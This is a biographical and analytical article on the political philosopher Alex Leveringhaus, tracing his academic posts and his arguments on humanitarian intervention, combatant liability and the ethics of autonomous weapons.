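# Alex Leveringhaus: career and work on the ethics of war and military technology

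## Training and academic posts, from the LSE to Surrey

Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher at the University of Surrey who writes on the ethics of war. Their best-known work is on autonomous weapons, which, once programmed, can find and attack a target without further human guidance. Leveringhaus argues that a human's ability to decide not to kill at the moment of attack has moral value, and that these weapons remove it. Earlier, they wrote on military humanitarian intervention, in which outside states use armed force to stop atrocities within another state, and they have since returned to that subject to study how new technology affects it. Both lines of work belong to just war theory, the branch of ethics about when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought.

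### London and Frankfurt

Leveringhaus took a first degree in English literature and politics at Oxford Brookes University, according to Robohub's *Alexander Leveringhaus*, a profile on a robotics news site. Leveringhaus then took a master's in political theory and a doctorate in government at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Cécile Fabre, who works on the ethics of war, and Paul Kelly, a political theorist who works on liberalism, supervised the doctorate. Leveringhaus later wrote a critique of Fabre's book on espionage. The thesis, *Killing to rescue?*, defends military humanitarian intervention. The LSE's catalogue dates it to 2010, but Leveringhaus received the degree in March 2011, according to Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften's *Alexander Leveringhaus*, a profile from the research institute near Frankfurt where Leveringhaus went next.

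While finishing the thesis, Leveringhaus taught political theory in the LSE's Department of Government and won a teaching prize there. Biographies disagree about when this post ended. Robohub and the Forschungskolleg list Leveringhaus as LSE Fellow from 2008 to 2010, but Coursalytics' *Alexander Leveringhaus*, a copy of a later Manchester staff biography, gives 2008 to 2011. The earlier end date seems safer, because the Forschungskolleg profile dates from within about a year of the events, and the Manchester text itself says the post covered the last two years of the doctorate, which fits 2008 to 2010 better.

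In the summer semester of 2011 Leveringhaus taught just war theory as a guest at the Technical University of Darmstadt. That September they took up a postdoctoral fellowship at Justitia Amplificata, a research group on justice at Goethe University Frankfurt. The political philosophers Stefan Gosepath and Rainer Forst led the group, as Frye (2011) reported in *Gerechtigkeit vor der Höhe* for the university's research magazine. Its fellows worked at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, the university's institute for advanced study in nearby Bad Homburg, so some biographies mention Frankfurt and others the institute. The institute's August 2011 announcement, *Vier Neue für's Kolleg*, introduced Leveringhaus as a German political theorist who would stay until August 2012, but they left in April to start a post at Oxford in May.

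Shortly after NATO intervened in Libya, Leveringhaus proposed to study the "Responsibility to Protect" in Frankfurt. States had developed this principle after failing to stop the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Leveringhaus thought its foundations were unclear and wanted to explain why intervention might sometimes be required as well as permitted. They also planned to examine how theories of global justice bear on just war theory, and how people in a society recovering from conflict can repair their moral relationships, for example through truth commissions. Leveringhaus was then preparing two books, an introduction to just war theory in German and a monograph on humanitarian intervention. Their work on weapons technology began with the next job.

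### Oxford and Delft

Leveringhaus held a research fellowship at Oxford from May 2012 to May 2015. His biographies from those years list several titles and affiliations because two Oxford bodies and a Dutch university were involved in the fellowship.

The fellowship was at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC). *Robo-Wars*, a 2014 policy paper by Leveringhaus and Giacca, describes ELAC as an interdisciplinary programme on how law, norms and institutions can restrain, prevent and end armed conflict. It began in 2008 with money from the Oxford Martin School, and in Leveringhaus's time it was part of the university's Department of Politics and International Relations, with links to the law and philosophy faculties. It now belongs to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, according to the notes on two of its members on the *Author* page of Opinio Juris, an international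 law blog.

Leveringhaus was also a James Martin Fellow of the Oxford Martin School, a research community that works across Oxford's departments on major problems of the coming decades. In 2014 it had over 300 scholars in more than 30 teams, working on subjects from geoengineering to ageing populations. The school was also ELAC's original funder. By 2013 Leveringhaus was a Research Member of Wolfson College too, according to their *Author profile* on E-IR, a website about international relations.

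The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded the research project behind the post, "Military Human Enhancement: Design for Responsibility and Combat Systems", which ELAC ran with the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology at Delft University of Technology. 3TU, a federation of three Dutch technical universities, has since become 4TU after a fourth joined. Leveringhaus held a joint appointment at ELAC and the Delft centre but was based in Oxford, and collaborated with Tjerk de Greef, a researcher in Delft. The grant was €518,186 and covered December 2011 to December 2014, according to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Military Human Enhancement*.

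In the project's title, "enhancement" meant the computer systems that gather and sort information for military staff and so shape their choice of targets, not drugs or implants. The researchers set out to write design principles that would keep such systems within the law and morality of war. They also asked whether soldiers who rely on these systems can still meet the demands of just war theory, and whether the theory itself needs restating now that computers do so much of the work. The University of Oxford's *Military Human Enhancement* lists the same three aims. The Dutch team planned to examine the next generation of command systems, which the Dutch navy, the country's defence academy and a software group in its defence ministry were developing. According to Robohub, Leveringhaus worked on how information technology in targeting affects the conduct of war, including its effects on the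 moral psychology of combatants.

This helps explain how a theorist of humanitarian intervention came to write about robots. In the Delft project, Leveringhaus worked with engineers on systems that help a human choose a target, which leads easily to questions about systems that need no human help. The collaboration also continued in print after the grant ended. *Design for responsibility* (de Greef and Leveringhaus, 2015) still listed both an Oxford and a Delft affiliation for Leveringhaus.

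During the last two years of the fellowship, Leveringhaus also held a smaller award of their own, a Small Research Grant from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. It funded work on the ethics of cyber technologies and bio-enhancement in the military. Bio-enhancement uses biological means, such as drugs, to improve what soldiers can do, a kind of enhancement the Dutch project did not cover.

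The period between the end of the fellowship and the next post is less well documented. The author note in Leveringhaus's book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) lists them as a Research Associate at ELAC and a James Martin Fellow at the Oxford Martin School after the joint appointment with Delft had ended. However, *Alex Leveringhaus*, a contributor's biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, dates both the ELAC and Martin fellowships to 2012–15. Most likely, Leveringhaus kept a looser tie to Oxford for some time after the funded post ended.

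### Manchester and Surrey

In September 2016 Leveringhaus moved to the Department of Politics at the University of Manchester on a three-year Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The fellowship supported a project on drones, armed groups and humanitarian intervention. At Manchester, Leveringhaus worked closely with James Pattison, another theorist of intervention, and took part in the Manchester Centre for Political Theory (MANCEPT). Coursalytics, a business course directory, lists them under Alliance Manchester Business School, but the biography on the same page and the other sources give the politics department.

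Leveringhaus joined the University of Surrey in January 2018, sixteen months into the Leverhulme award. They state in the University of Surrey's *Dr Alex Leveringhaus* that they came from Manchester, not directly from Oxford. The author note in the 2016 book doesn't mention the Manchester post because the book came out some months before the post began.

Leveringhaus had contact with Surrey well before his appointment there. Sir Michael Aaronson, a former head of Save the Children UK, founded the university's Centre for International Intervention, which Leveringhaus now co-directs. Aaronson co-edited a 2013 volume that included a chapter by Leveringhaus and de Greef, and the following year he was one of the two reviewers of the *Robo-Wars* policy paper.

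In their Surrey profile, which was still online in August 2026, Leveringhaus writes that they "will convene" a course on political ideologies from the winter semester of 2019, so the account of their teaching dates from that year or earlier. At that time they ran the core undergraduate course in political philosophy, from Plato to Marx, and a postgraduate module on global governance, and co-taught another on the politics of intervention. They had supervised dissertations on topics ranging from abortion rights and biomedical enhancement in sport to the moral standing of soldiers. They also coordinated a university interest group on ethics and artificial intelligence and were an affiliate of the Surrey Centre for Law and Philosophy. Any of these duties may have changed since.

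In November 2026 the University of Surrey's *People*, the staff page of its new Centre for the Study of Global Power Competition, listed Leveringhaus among the centre's experts as Lecturer in Political Theory and Co-Director of the Centre for International Intervention. The biography there repeats the older profile, so it adds no evidence about the present, but the intervention centre's own staff page gave the same title in June 2026.

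### Just war theory and autonomous weapons

Just war theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns going to war, including whether a state has a good enough cause and whether the harm of fighting would be out of proportion to the wrong it aims to put right. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct once the fighting has begun, and its basic distinction is between combatants, who take part in the fighting, and non-combatants. Soldiers may aim at combatants but not at non-combatants (the principle of discrimination). They may foresee that an attack on a military target will also kill civilians, but those deaths must not be excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality), and they may use no more force than the aim requires (necessity). International humanitarian law, which applies during armed conflict, contains versions of all three rules. On the traditional view, the two parts are independent,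 so a soldier who obeys the rules of conduct does no wrong even in an unjust war. Many recent philosophers reject that view, and the dispute matters a good deal for Leveringhaus's early work.

Most just war theory takes a state's self-defence as its central case, and humanitarian intervention does not fit it. Bellamy, in *Humanitarian intervention*, defines the practice as the use of military force by outsiders for primarily humanitarian purposes, usually against the wishes of the host government. Often that government is attacking part of its own population. The intervening state is not under attack itself and fights on behalf of strangers, on the territory of a state that would ordinarily have a right to be left alone. A defender of intervention has to explain why that right does not rule it out. The target state's soldiers raise another question, since some may have had no part in the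 atrocities and may only be defending their country against a foreign army.

Military writers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain, which is a useful starting point for understanding autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus and Giacca divide it into five steps: observe, analyse, decide, act and assess. With a remotely piloted drone, a human operator controls the central steps, perhaps from thousands of miles away, and is therefore "in the loop". An autonomous weapon completes the whole chain by itself after a human has programmed it. If an operator stands by and can override the weapon, that person is "on the loop"; if nobody does, the human is "out of the loop". Which term applies depends on how people operate the machine as well as how it is built. In 2014 Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry robot with two machine guns on the border between the Koreas, could track and identify targets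 up to 2.5 kilometres away. An operator controlled it remotely, but in principle it could have worked without one.

These weapons were largely a prospect when Leveringhaus began to write about them, but they are now in use. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that their operators could no longer control once they were on their way. The drones' software was trained to identify fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, though he adds that the three were not the target. He thinks the attack was probably still a war crime, because it treated every fuel canister as a target.

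## From humanitarian intervention to military robots, 2010–2014

### A right to rescue

Leveringhaus's doctoral thesis begins with rescue killing, in which someone kills an unjust attacker to save the attacker's victim. Leveringhaus argues that the rescuer has a right to step in and is not merely blameless. If so, the attacker has a duty not to fight back.

The thesis then applies this argument to states. The attacker becomes a state that commits "Atrocity Crimes" against those under its rule. In Leveringhaus's later work, this term covers genocide, politically motivated mass murder, enslavement and ethnic cleansing. Such a state forfeits its equal standing among sovereign states, and with it the claim to be left alone. An outside state that sends in troops to stop these crimes therefore breaks no duty to the target state. Like the rescuer, it has a moral right to act, so the target state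 has a duty not to resist. Leveringhaus calls this the "other-defensive conception" of military humanitarian intervention.

The argument takes this form because it rests on non-consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right does not depend only on its results, so rights and duties can forbid acts with good outcomes. A consequentialist could defend an intervention by comparing the lives it saves with the lives it takes. For Leveringhaus, that comparison could not be enough to justify intervention while the target state kept its right to be left alone.

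In further support of the case, Leveringhaus argues that atrocities are such grave evils that a military response to them can be presumed proportionate, though a particular war may do more damage than it prevents. They add that a state that commits atrocities no longer fulfils a sovereign's purpose of keeping the peace among the people it rules, so interveners must help to rebuild stable political institutions as well as stop the killing. The thesis then discusses humanitarian occupation, the immunity of non-combatants and the basis of a duty to intervene.

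The analogy does not show why an intervener may kill soldiers who took no part in the atrocities. Leveringhaus still has to justify this, even if their state has a duty not to resist.

### Soldiers who defend a guilty state

Leveringhaus took up that problem in an article that began as a paper for an LSE seminar. He presented another version at a conference in 2008. The philosophy journal *Utilitas* published the article in 2012 as part of a discussion of Jeff McMahan's book *Killing in War*, alongside papers by Cécile Fabre and Victor Tadros. In the book, McMahan considers who is liable to attack, meaning who has lost the moral claim not to be attacked, for instance by posing an unjust threat.

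Michael Walzer, McMahan's main opponent, holds that soldiers on both sides lose this claim because they threaten each other, and so fight as moral equals whatever their cause. McMahan starts from ordinary self-defence. He argues that whoever is morally responsible for a situation in which someone must suffer harm should bear that harm. An attacker is therefore liable to be harmed, while a victim who fights back is not. McMahan applies this to war and concludes that soldiers with an unjust cause may not kill soldiers with a just one.

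In *The moral status of combatants during military humanitarian intervention*, Leveringhaus sides with McMahan. Walzer mentions that soldiers are often conscripts or patriots, but Leveringhaus replies that these facts only excuse soldiers for killing and do not show that the people they kill had lost their rights. Intervention makes the difficulty worse, because if posing a threat is enough for liability, soldiers in the middle of a massacre could claim self-defence against the troops sent to stop them. McMahan's account has trouble with intervention too, because the target state's regular soldiers threaten nobody when the foreign army first attacks them.

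The soldiers who carry out the atrocities are the easier case. Leveringhaus judges them by two tests from the Nuremberg trials. To defend themselves by saying they were following orders, soldiers must show that they believed the orders were morally and legally permissible ("moral perception") and that they had no other reasonable course ("moral choice"). Leveringhaus thinks perpetrators often fail both tests. The Serb forces who executed 8,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica met no resistance, so they could not have mistaken their victims for a threat. In a German police battalion studied by the historian Christopher Browning, officers asked the men whether they wanted to take part in killing Jews in occupied Poland. Most agreed, although there is no documented case of a man losing his life for refusing. Such perpetrators are to blame for the threat they pose, and Leveringhaus allows interveners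 to kill more of them, if necessary, than of attackers who are responsible but less culpable.

Child soldiers do not fit this account, because they lack the moral agency that liability requires. Leveringhaus accepts that they keep their right not to be attacked, but argues that interveners may override it when the victims are many and the harm to them is intolerable. Numbers alone would not be enough, since nobody may kill an innocent person to spare a million people a mild one-second electric shock. Interveners must also accept greater risks to themselves when they face children than when they face adults.

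Leveringhaus applies the idea of complicity, borrowed from criminal law, to regular soldiers. Someone who distracts the police three blocks from a bank robbery is an accomplice, even without entering the bank or handing the robbers anything. A soldier who holds off an intervening army likewise gives the killers behind the lines time to continue. Leveringhaus calls this the "Argument from Derivative Liability". It applies even to the "Patriotic Soldier", who opposes the atrocities and wants only to protect the country, but knows that resistance will prolong them. Some theorists of complicity would require an intention to take part in the wrong. Leveringhaus requires only that the soldier be morally responsible for helping.

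Much therefore depends on what soldiers know. Leveringhaus doubts that even an authoritarian state can hide mass killing completely, and notes that many Cambodians had heard of the Khmer Rouge's killing fields. A soldier who never considers that a violent regime might order atrocities is ignoring an obvious possibility. But one example is weak support for a general rule, and some conscripts will have heard only their government's account of the war. The reasoning could also extend to civilians. If knowingly helping to keep the interveners out is enough for liability, a civilian who repairs roads for the defending troops may be liable too, which would weaken the immunity of non-combatants. In *Individual Liability in War*, published in the same issue, McMahan (2012) replied to Leveringhaus, Fabre and Tadros.

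### The turn to technology

By the time the article appeared, Leveringhaus had started work in Oxford on the project with Delft about "design for responsibility". That July, the Centre for International Intervention at Surrey held a two-day workshop on how precision weapons were changing intervention. A report and a book followed, both with chapters by Leveringhaus and de Greef. But the programme, the University of Surrey's *Hitting the Target?* (2012), lists neither of them among the speakers or participants, so the workshop may not be where Leveringhaus brought the two subjects together.

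They probably joined at the publication stage. According to the University of Surrey's workshop report, after the event the organisers planned an edited book and a policy brief with the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The brief, *Hitting the Target?*, came out the following March, and most but not all of its chapters came from workshop papers (Aaronson and Johnson 2013). The Delft project, already under way by then, is still the better explanation for the change of subject.

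The chapter in the brief connects humanitarian intervention with military robots. It opens with military humanitarian intervention and NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo, which the writer Michael Ignatieff had called a "virtual war" because NATO's forces fought from a distance while only Serbs and Kosovars died. Some philosophers had welcomed drones for such missions, arguing that they do less damage than a ground invasion and that states might be more willing to stop atrocities if their own soldiers were safe. Leveringhaus and de Greef asked how drones affect their operators' moral perception. The *Utilitas* article had used moral perception as a test of whether to blame a soldier afterwards, and the chapter also treated it as something that engineers could protect or damage through their designs.

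### Operators and machines as partners

Leveringhaus and de Greef found that distance could affect an operator's judgement in either direction. A drone can watch an area for hours and send back detailed pictures, which gives its operator a better view than the abstract symbols on a naval defence screen. The operator is also safe, whereas fear contributed to the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, where American soldiers took villagers for disguised guerrillas. A calmer person might have seen the difference. But boredom makes people less alert, and a camera overhead can miss the facial expressions and gestures that show whether someone is a threat. It also reveals little about why people are fighting. Operators may receive too little information, or so much that they overlook what matters morally.

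The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed dealing with human error by letting machines make the decisions. Leveringhaus and de Greef thought this would replace one faulty system with another, since machines could not interpret human behaviour well enough to tell a combatant from a civilian. They instead proposed an "e-partnership", in which operator and machine divide the work under a "working agreement". The operator might let the machine identify objects that are easy to classify, but would keep control of the ambiguous ones.

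Their evidence came from an earlier experiment by de Greef and two colleagues. Eight navy officers tried a prototype combat workstation with working agreements and compared it with a more static version that resembled the equipment then used on frigates. With the prototype, they identified objects 60 per cent faster overall and 42 per cent faster in the complex cases. They also liked concentrating on the harder tasks. This is encouraging, but the test was small and measured speed, and a faster officer does not necessarily notice more morally relevant facts. Leveringhaus and de Greef claimed only that the effect on moral perception was "potentially" positive.

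De Greef and Leveringhaus presented the idea at a conference on decision making in Marseille in May 2013, in *Safeguarding moral perception and responsibility via a partnership approach*. Two years later, they published a fuller version, the "partnership architecture", in which the machine assesses the situation independently and at the same time as the operator, even when both are dealing with the same object. The system stores and compares the two assessments. If they differ, the operator has a reason to look again and may notice something they had missed. A working agreement sets out in advance which tasks and objects the machine handles, and designers can start with little automation and add more as trust grows.

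The design was also meant to prevent a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Operators are responsible for the terms of their working agreements, and even when a drone carries out a whole mission alone, someone in the chain of command decided to send it. There is therefore someone to question afterwards, but de Greef and Leveringhaus left open questions of foresight and negligence, such as how much blame that person deserves for an error they could not have foreseen.

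Their chapter in the 2014 book is titled *Keeping the human 'in-the-loop': A qualified defence of autonomous weapons*. The title and subtitle seem to conflict, since an operator in the loop decides each attack. Leveringhaus and Giacca cite the chapter for a more detailed version of their argument that robots should work with human operators and support their decisions, especially under stress, instead of acting without direct supervision. If that is the chapter's argument, its defence of autonomous weapons is heavily qualified.

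### Against the campaign to ban "killer robots"

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The following year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium on their development. Leveringhaus discussed the issue on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 30 May 2013. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Alex Leveringhaus discusses Lethal Autonomous Robotics (LARs)*, Leveringhaus argued that attempts at a ban would have little effect because military technology was already moving towards such weapons. They also thought critics argued as if the military were "going to abolish itself", leaving an army without targeting procedures or a chain of command.

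Five days later, Leveringhaus (2013) set out the case in full in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, asking how anyone could ban a weapon that nobody had defined. If an autonomous weapon is one that works without an operator, a landmine is an autonomous weapon. If it must also sense and analyse its surroundings, decide and act, missile defences already did some of this on their own. Leveringhaus then described three fallacies in the campaign.

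Leveringhaus disputed the belief that armed forces would use autonomous weapons everywhere and for every task. Leveringhaus agreed that machines could hardly tell combatants from civilians, but said that engineers were designing many of these weapons for targets with a clear signature, such as the signals from a radar station. Some uses might be lawful and others not, so a blanket ban was unjustified. Leveringhaus gave the example of Taranis, a British stealth aircraft then in development, and described it as able to destroy radar stations by itself. Taranis was a poor example. A year later, Leveringhaus and Giacca wrote that it carried no weapons and could not select its own targets.

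Leveringhaus also rejected the claim that robots would make war riskless and therefore more common. The United States had many drones in 2013 but was anxious to stay out of Syria's civil war, partly because Russia and China backed the Syrian government. This shows that technology alone does not determine whether a state goes to war. Critics can accept that and still argue that safer weapons make some wars more likely, particularly against enemies without powerful allies.

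The remaining fallacy was that robots would decide who lives and who dies. Leveringhaus replied that a robot is not a moral agent, because it makes no sense to praise or blame it. Humans build the machine and program it to attack particular targets, so the moral question is whether they may use it for that purpose. Soldiers do not choose their own targets either, because they act under orders.

The early position is at its most persuasive here. It returns responsibility to the people who build, program and deploy the weapon, and it shows how much of the campaign's language treated machines as if they were people. But in its comparison with soldiers, the essay did not consider that a soldier can refuse an order and a programmed weapon cannot, although Leveringhaus's own article on intervention had blamed perpetrators partly because they could have refused. The essay ended with other worries,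 including hacking and the unpredictable results if the algorithms of different robots began to interact.

### *Robo-Wars*

In a more cautious policy paper from 2014, Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca, an international lawyer at Oxford, recommended that states regulate robotic weapons case by case. They started from a distinction in international humanitarian law between the nature of a weapon and its use. An assault rifle is lawful even though someone can fire it at civilians, while poison is unlawful however it is used. They thought autonomous weapons were more like the rifle. A machine that cannot recognise civilians might still be lawful on the high seas, in a desert or in outer space, or against other machines.

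Elsewhere, Leveringhaus and Giacca doubted that such weapons could meet the law's demands. A robot would have to tell a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a real one, and a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded fighter. To judge proportionality, it would have to weigh civilian lives against military gains whose value changes during a battle, and they saw no sensible way to assign a fixed number to either. A commander could make the judgement beforehand and program the result into the weapon, but the situation might change before the weapon attacked. Human officers make mistakes too, so Leveringhaus and Giacca put the burden of proof on those who believed machines could do better.

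Leveringhaus and Giacca nevertheless opposed a ban. They argued that autonomous weapons differ only by degree from automated systems that few people object to, that the available definitions could cover both, and that some uses would be lawful. In their view, states that had already invested heavily would not support a complete ban, and any treaty those states did sign would probably contain many exceptions to protect their own systems. These last two points are predictions about politics and would not show that a ban was wrong in principle. Leveringhaus and Giacca also found Heyns's moratorium too vague about what states needed to clarify. They considered existing law insufficient because it does not deal with the danger of an arms race or the possibility that weaker enemies would turn to attacks on civilians.

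Their recommendations were closer to the campaign's aims than their opposition to a ban suggests. They argued that operators should be able to override a robot at any stage, so weapons with a human truly out of the loop were "not desirable". They also wanted designers to make it possible to trace who programmed a robot and why it acted as it did, perhaps with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Above all, they said armed forces should not use autonomous weapons directly against humans and should deploy them mainly where they are unlikely to encounter people. The second condition matters because a weapon aimed only at objects can still kill bystanders, as the Zaporizhzhia attack showed.

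In the paper, Leveringhaus and Giacca saw little scope for using autonomous weapons lawfully in civil wars and humanitarian emergencies, which counts against sending them on the rescue missions that the thesis had defended. They also warned that precise strikes could create the illusion that peace is easy to achieve, when Bosnia and Kosovo had needed large international missions to rebuild them. Weapons could not do this rebuilding, which the thesis had made part of the purpose of intervention.

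A short passage headed "Who pulls the trigger?" added an argument missing from the 2013 essay. Leveringhaus and Giacca noted that some soldiers kill many people in war, but others find that they cannot fire at the enemy, out of mercy, pity, compassion or abhorrence. An autonomous weapon will shoot if someone has programmed it to. They described killing as a choice that every soldier must justify to their own conscience, and suggested that if anyone has to pull a trigger, it should be "pulled, or not pulled, by a human hand". They made the argument in a single paragraph and introduced it with "it could be argued". Leveringhaus was by then preparing *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, in which the possibility of not pulling the trigger became central to the argument.

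## The argument against replacing human agency in killing, 2016–2022

### A soldier can hold fire

Two years after *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus turned its short passage about who pulls the trigger into a full argument. Leveringhaus (2016), in *What's so bad about killer robots?*, set it out for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, and the book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, from the same year, gives it a chapter. The article went online in March 2016 but reached a printed issue only in 2018, so scholars cite it under both dates. Leveringhaus calls it the argument from human agency. It has three premises and a conclusion:

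1. A soldier with an enemy in their sights can decide not to shoot, even under orders and even when the killing would be lawful.
2. This ability has moral value, because soldiers sometimes use it out of pity, mercy or empathy for a fellow human being.
3. An autonomous weapon lacks the ability. It has only "artificial agency", meaning that it can act on its surroundings and change them without being a moral agent. Once it has found a target of the kind its programmer specified, it attacks.
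4. An army that sends the weapon in a soldier's place therefore removes the chance to revise the decision to kill. Something of value is lost, even if the target has no right to be spared.

In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) illustrate the idea with a story Michael Walzer had also discussed, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a "fellow-creature", and he did not fire. The laws of war would have allowed him to shoot, and a robot ordered to attack enemy soldiers would have done so.

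Leveringhaus kept the 2013 essay's claim that a robot only carries out decisions humans have made. In the essay, this claim was meant to calm the debate, but in 2016 Leveringhaus thought it should worry people, because a machine that only carries out a decision cannot reconsider it.

Leveringhaus assumes for the sake of argument that the weapon can identify its targets and obey the law, so the objection does not depend on the machine going wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had held that autonomous weapons raise new philosophical questions only if their abilities approach those of humans. In the book, Leveringhaus disagrees, while accepting that these weapons can be placed on a continuum with existing precision-guided ones. On the argument from human agency, even a fairly simple machine raises a new question if no person is present to reconsider the attack.

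In a 2017 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, Leveringhaus connected the argument to a broader account of distance in war. Distance can be geographical, as with a drone operator, or psychological, and the two do not always go together. Some drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress, while killers in the Rwandan genocide hacked their own neighbours to death. Someone who programs a robot is causally distant from its victims, because the machine carries out all the later steps. A landmine adds distance in time, since it may kill someone twenty years after a soldier buried it.

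Causal and temporal distance matter most in this argument because they make it difficult for anyone to change their mind about killing. Leveringhaus wanted to preserve the opportunity to reconsider, and called this "a strong moral argument" against developing or deploying weapons with automated kill chains. Leveringhaus did not think people should always choose mercy, however. It would be wrong, for instance, to spare a hostage-taker who is threatening a small child.

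### Responsibility gaps and dignity

In 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI, Leveringhaus (2022) asked what could justify that description and rejected two of the best-known answers.

One objection to autonomous weapons is the responsibility gap, which Sparrow had made prominent in 2007. Programmers cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, so it seems unfair to blame them if it does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. Nobody can sensibly punish the machine either. If killing in war is permissible only when someone can answer for it, it is wrong for armies to use these weapons.

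Leveringhaus questions that condition. It fits a tradition, derived from Thomas Aquinas, that judges a killing by the killer's intentions. Other philosophers focus on the person killed. On their view, attacking someone who is liable to attack may be permissible even if nobody can be held responsible for it. Leveringhaus also doubts that there is a gap in responsibility. The people who deploy the weapon cannot know exactly what it will do, but they know it is likely to do something unforeseen, and they choose to expose others to that risk. This partly answers the question of negligence that de Greef and Leveringhaus had left open in 2015, since commanders may be to blame for taking the risk even if they could not foresee the particular error.

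Leveringhaus adds that states can pay for the harm. The United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan and went on a shooting rampage, even though he had acted outside the chain of command. This reply is weaker, because a state can pay compensation without anyone accepting blame.

The other answer is that death by machine violates human dignity. Leveringhaus agrees that programming a weapon to kill civilians would violate their dignity, but so would bombing them deliberately. The argument is harder to apply to enemy combatants, since they have no claim against being attacked and their own states already use them as instruments. Critics object that a machine should not decide which combatants live or die.

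Leveringhaus replies by distinguishing two choices. The programmer makes the "macro-choice" that the weapon will attack enemy combatants. The machine then makes a "micro-choice" when it attacks one soldier and not the two beside him, perhaps for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Leveringhaus compares this with an artilleryman who fires a shell at enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers there, or none, and nobody may ever know why one died and another lived. The dead soldier was a combatant who happened to be where the shell landed. If the shell does not violate his dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine's micro-choice should.

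Critics could answer that the artilleryman at least understands what it is to lose a life. Leveringhaus doubts that soldiers in modern war meet this standard, since NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. A robot with a flamethrower would be repugnant because of the weapon it carries, not because of its autonomy. Sharkey (2018) had similarly concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but are not unique in this.

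The comparison with the shell is a good reply to the complaint about arbitrary selection. It also creates a difficulty for Leveringhaus, because an artilleryman cannot call back a shell after firing it.

### How strong the argument is

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus raises three challenges to the argument from human agency. One is why anyone should spare enemy combatants if they have no right to be spared. He answers that rights "do not always tell the whole moral story". A killing can be permissible and still undesirable, especially in war, where combatant status alone can be enough to make someone a target. For convenience, he adopts Walzer's division between combatants and non-combatants, although he had rejected Walzer's account of liability in 2012. His earlier view might have helped his answer, because if liability depends on what soldiers know and do, some conscripts will be barely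 liable, and the chance to spare them matters more.

Another objection is that the argument comes too late, because bombers and missiles have already made it difficult to revise a decision to kill. Leveringhaus replies that a bomber's crew must still decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody decides anything after deploying an out-of-the-loop weapon. But someone does decide to deploy it, just as someone decides to fire a shell. The difference seems to be how much can happen after the last human decision, since a shell soon lands but an autonomous weapon may search for a long time and then attack a person its programmer never saw.

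This makes the loss of human agency partly a matter of degree. Leveringhaus accepts much of that conclusion, writing that if operators on the loop have almost no time to override a weapon, many established weapons are more troubling than people assume. Systems that keep a human in the loop can raise the same problem. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of a campaign group for robot arms control, give the example of Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets for a person to approve. They cite a report of operators authorising as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A person working at that speed can refuse but has little time to think. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a 2025 policy brief, describes agency in such systems as distributed between people and machines, which makes it harder to say when human agency has been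 lost.

The last challenge is that the weapons might save lives. Since Leveringhaus does not think sparing an enemy soldier is strictly required, they concede that a large enough benefit could outweigh the loss of human agency. Their argument is weaker than one from dignity, which would rule out such trade-offs, and it "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar". Defenders of the weapons have to show that the humanitarian gains are large enough.

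Suppose a commander has to capture a fortified post beside a village. An attack by soldiers would probably kill six civilians, and one by an autonomous weapon would probably kill four. Both attacks would be lawful and would kill about the same number of enemy soldiers. If only results matter, the commander should use the weapon. A strict argument from dignity would forbid it however many civilians it saved. On Leveringhaus's view, saving two lives counts in the weapon's favour, but it may not be enough to justify an attack in which nobody can hold fire when a half-dressed man runs out of the post. The case for the weapon would be much stronger if the soldiers' attack would kill sixty civilians instead of six.

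Leveringhaus does not say how high the bar is, so people who accept the argument could still disagree about the original case. Because the number of enemy deaths in the example is the same either way, the commander gives up only the possibility of mercy, and it is not obvious that this possibility is worth even one civilian's life.

### Reviewers and critics

Group Captain Mark Phelps, a legal adviser in the Royal Air Force, reviewed the book favourably in the RAF's *Air Power Review*. He thought the argument from human agency raised a much harder question than objections that depend on present technology being immature. He noted that Leveringhaus had left out cyberwarfare, but accepted this as a way to focus on weapons close to completion. John Forge, who also writes on the ethics of weapons research, called the book "interesting and stimulating" in *Metascience*.

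In *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a master's thesis at Georgia State University, Cantrell objects that engineers could program mercy. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could try to capture enemies by default and kill only under specified conditions, such as when a member of its squad is about to be captured. Cantrell adds that human soldiers have a poor record of mercy. If the value of mercy lies in the lives it saves, this is a serious objection, because a cautious robot might spare more people than frightened soldiers would. But the programmer would write the rule before the attack, and nobody would reconsider the killing at the time. The rule might also fail to cover an unforeseen case, such as a man holding up his trousers.

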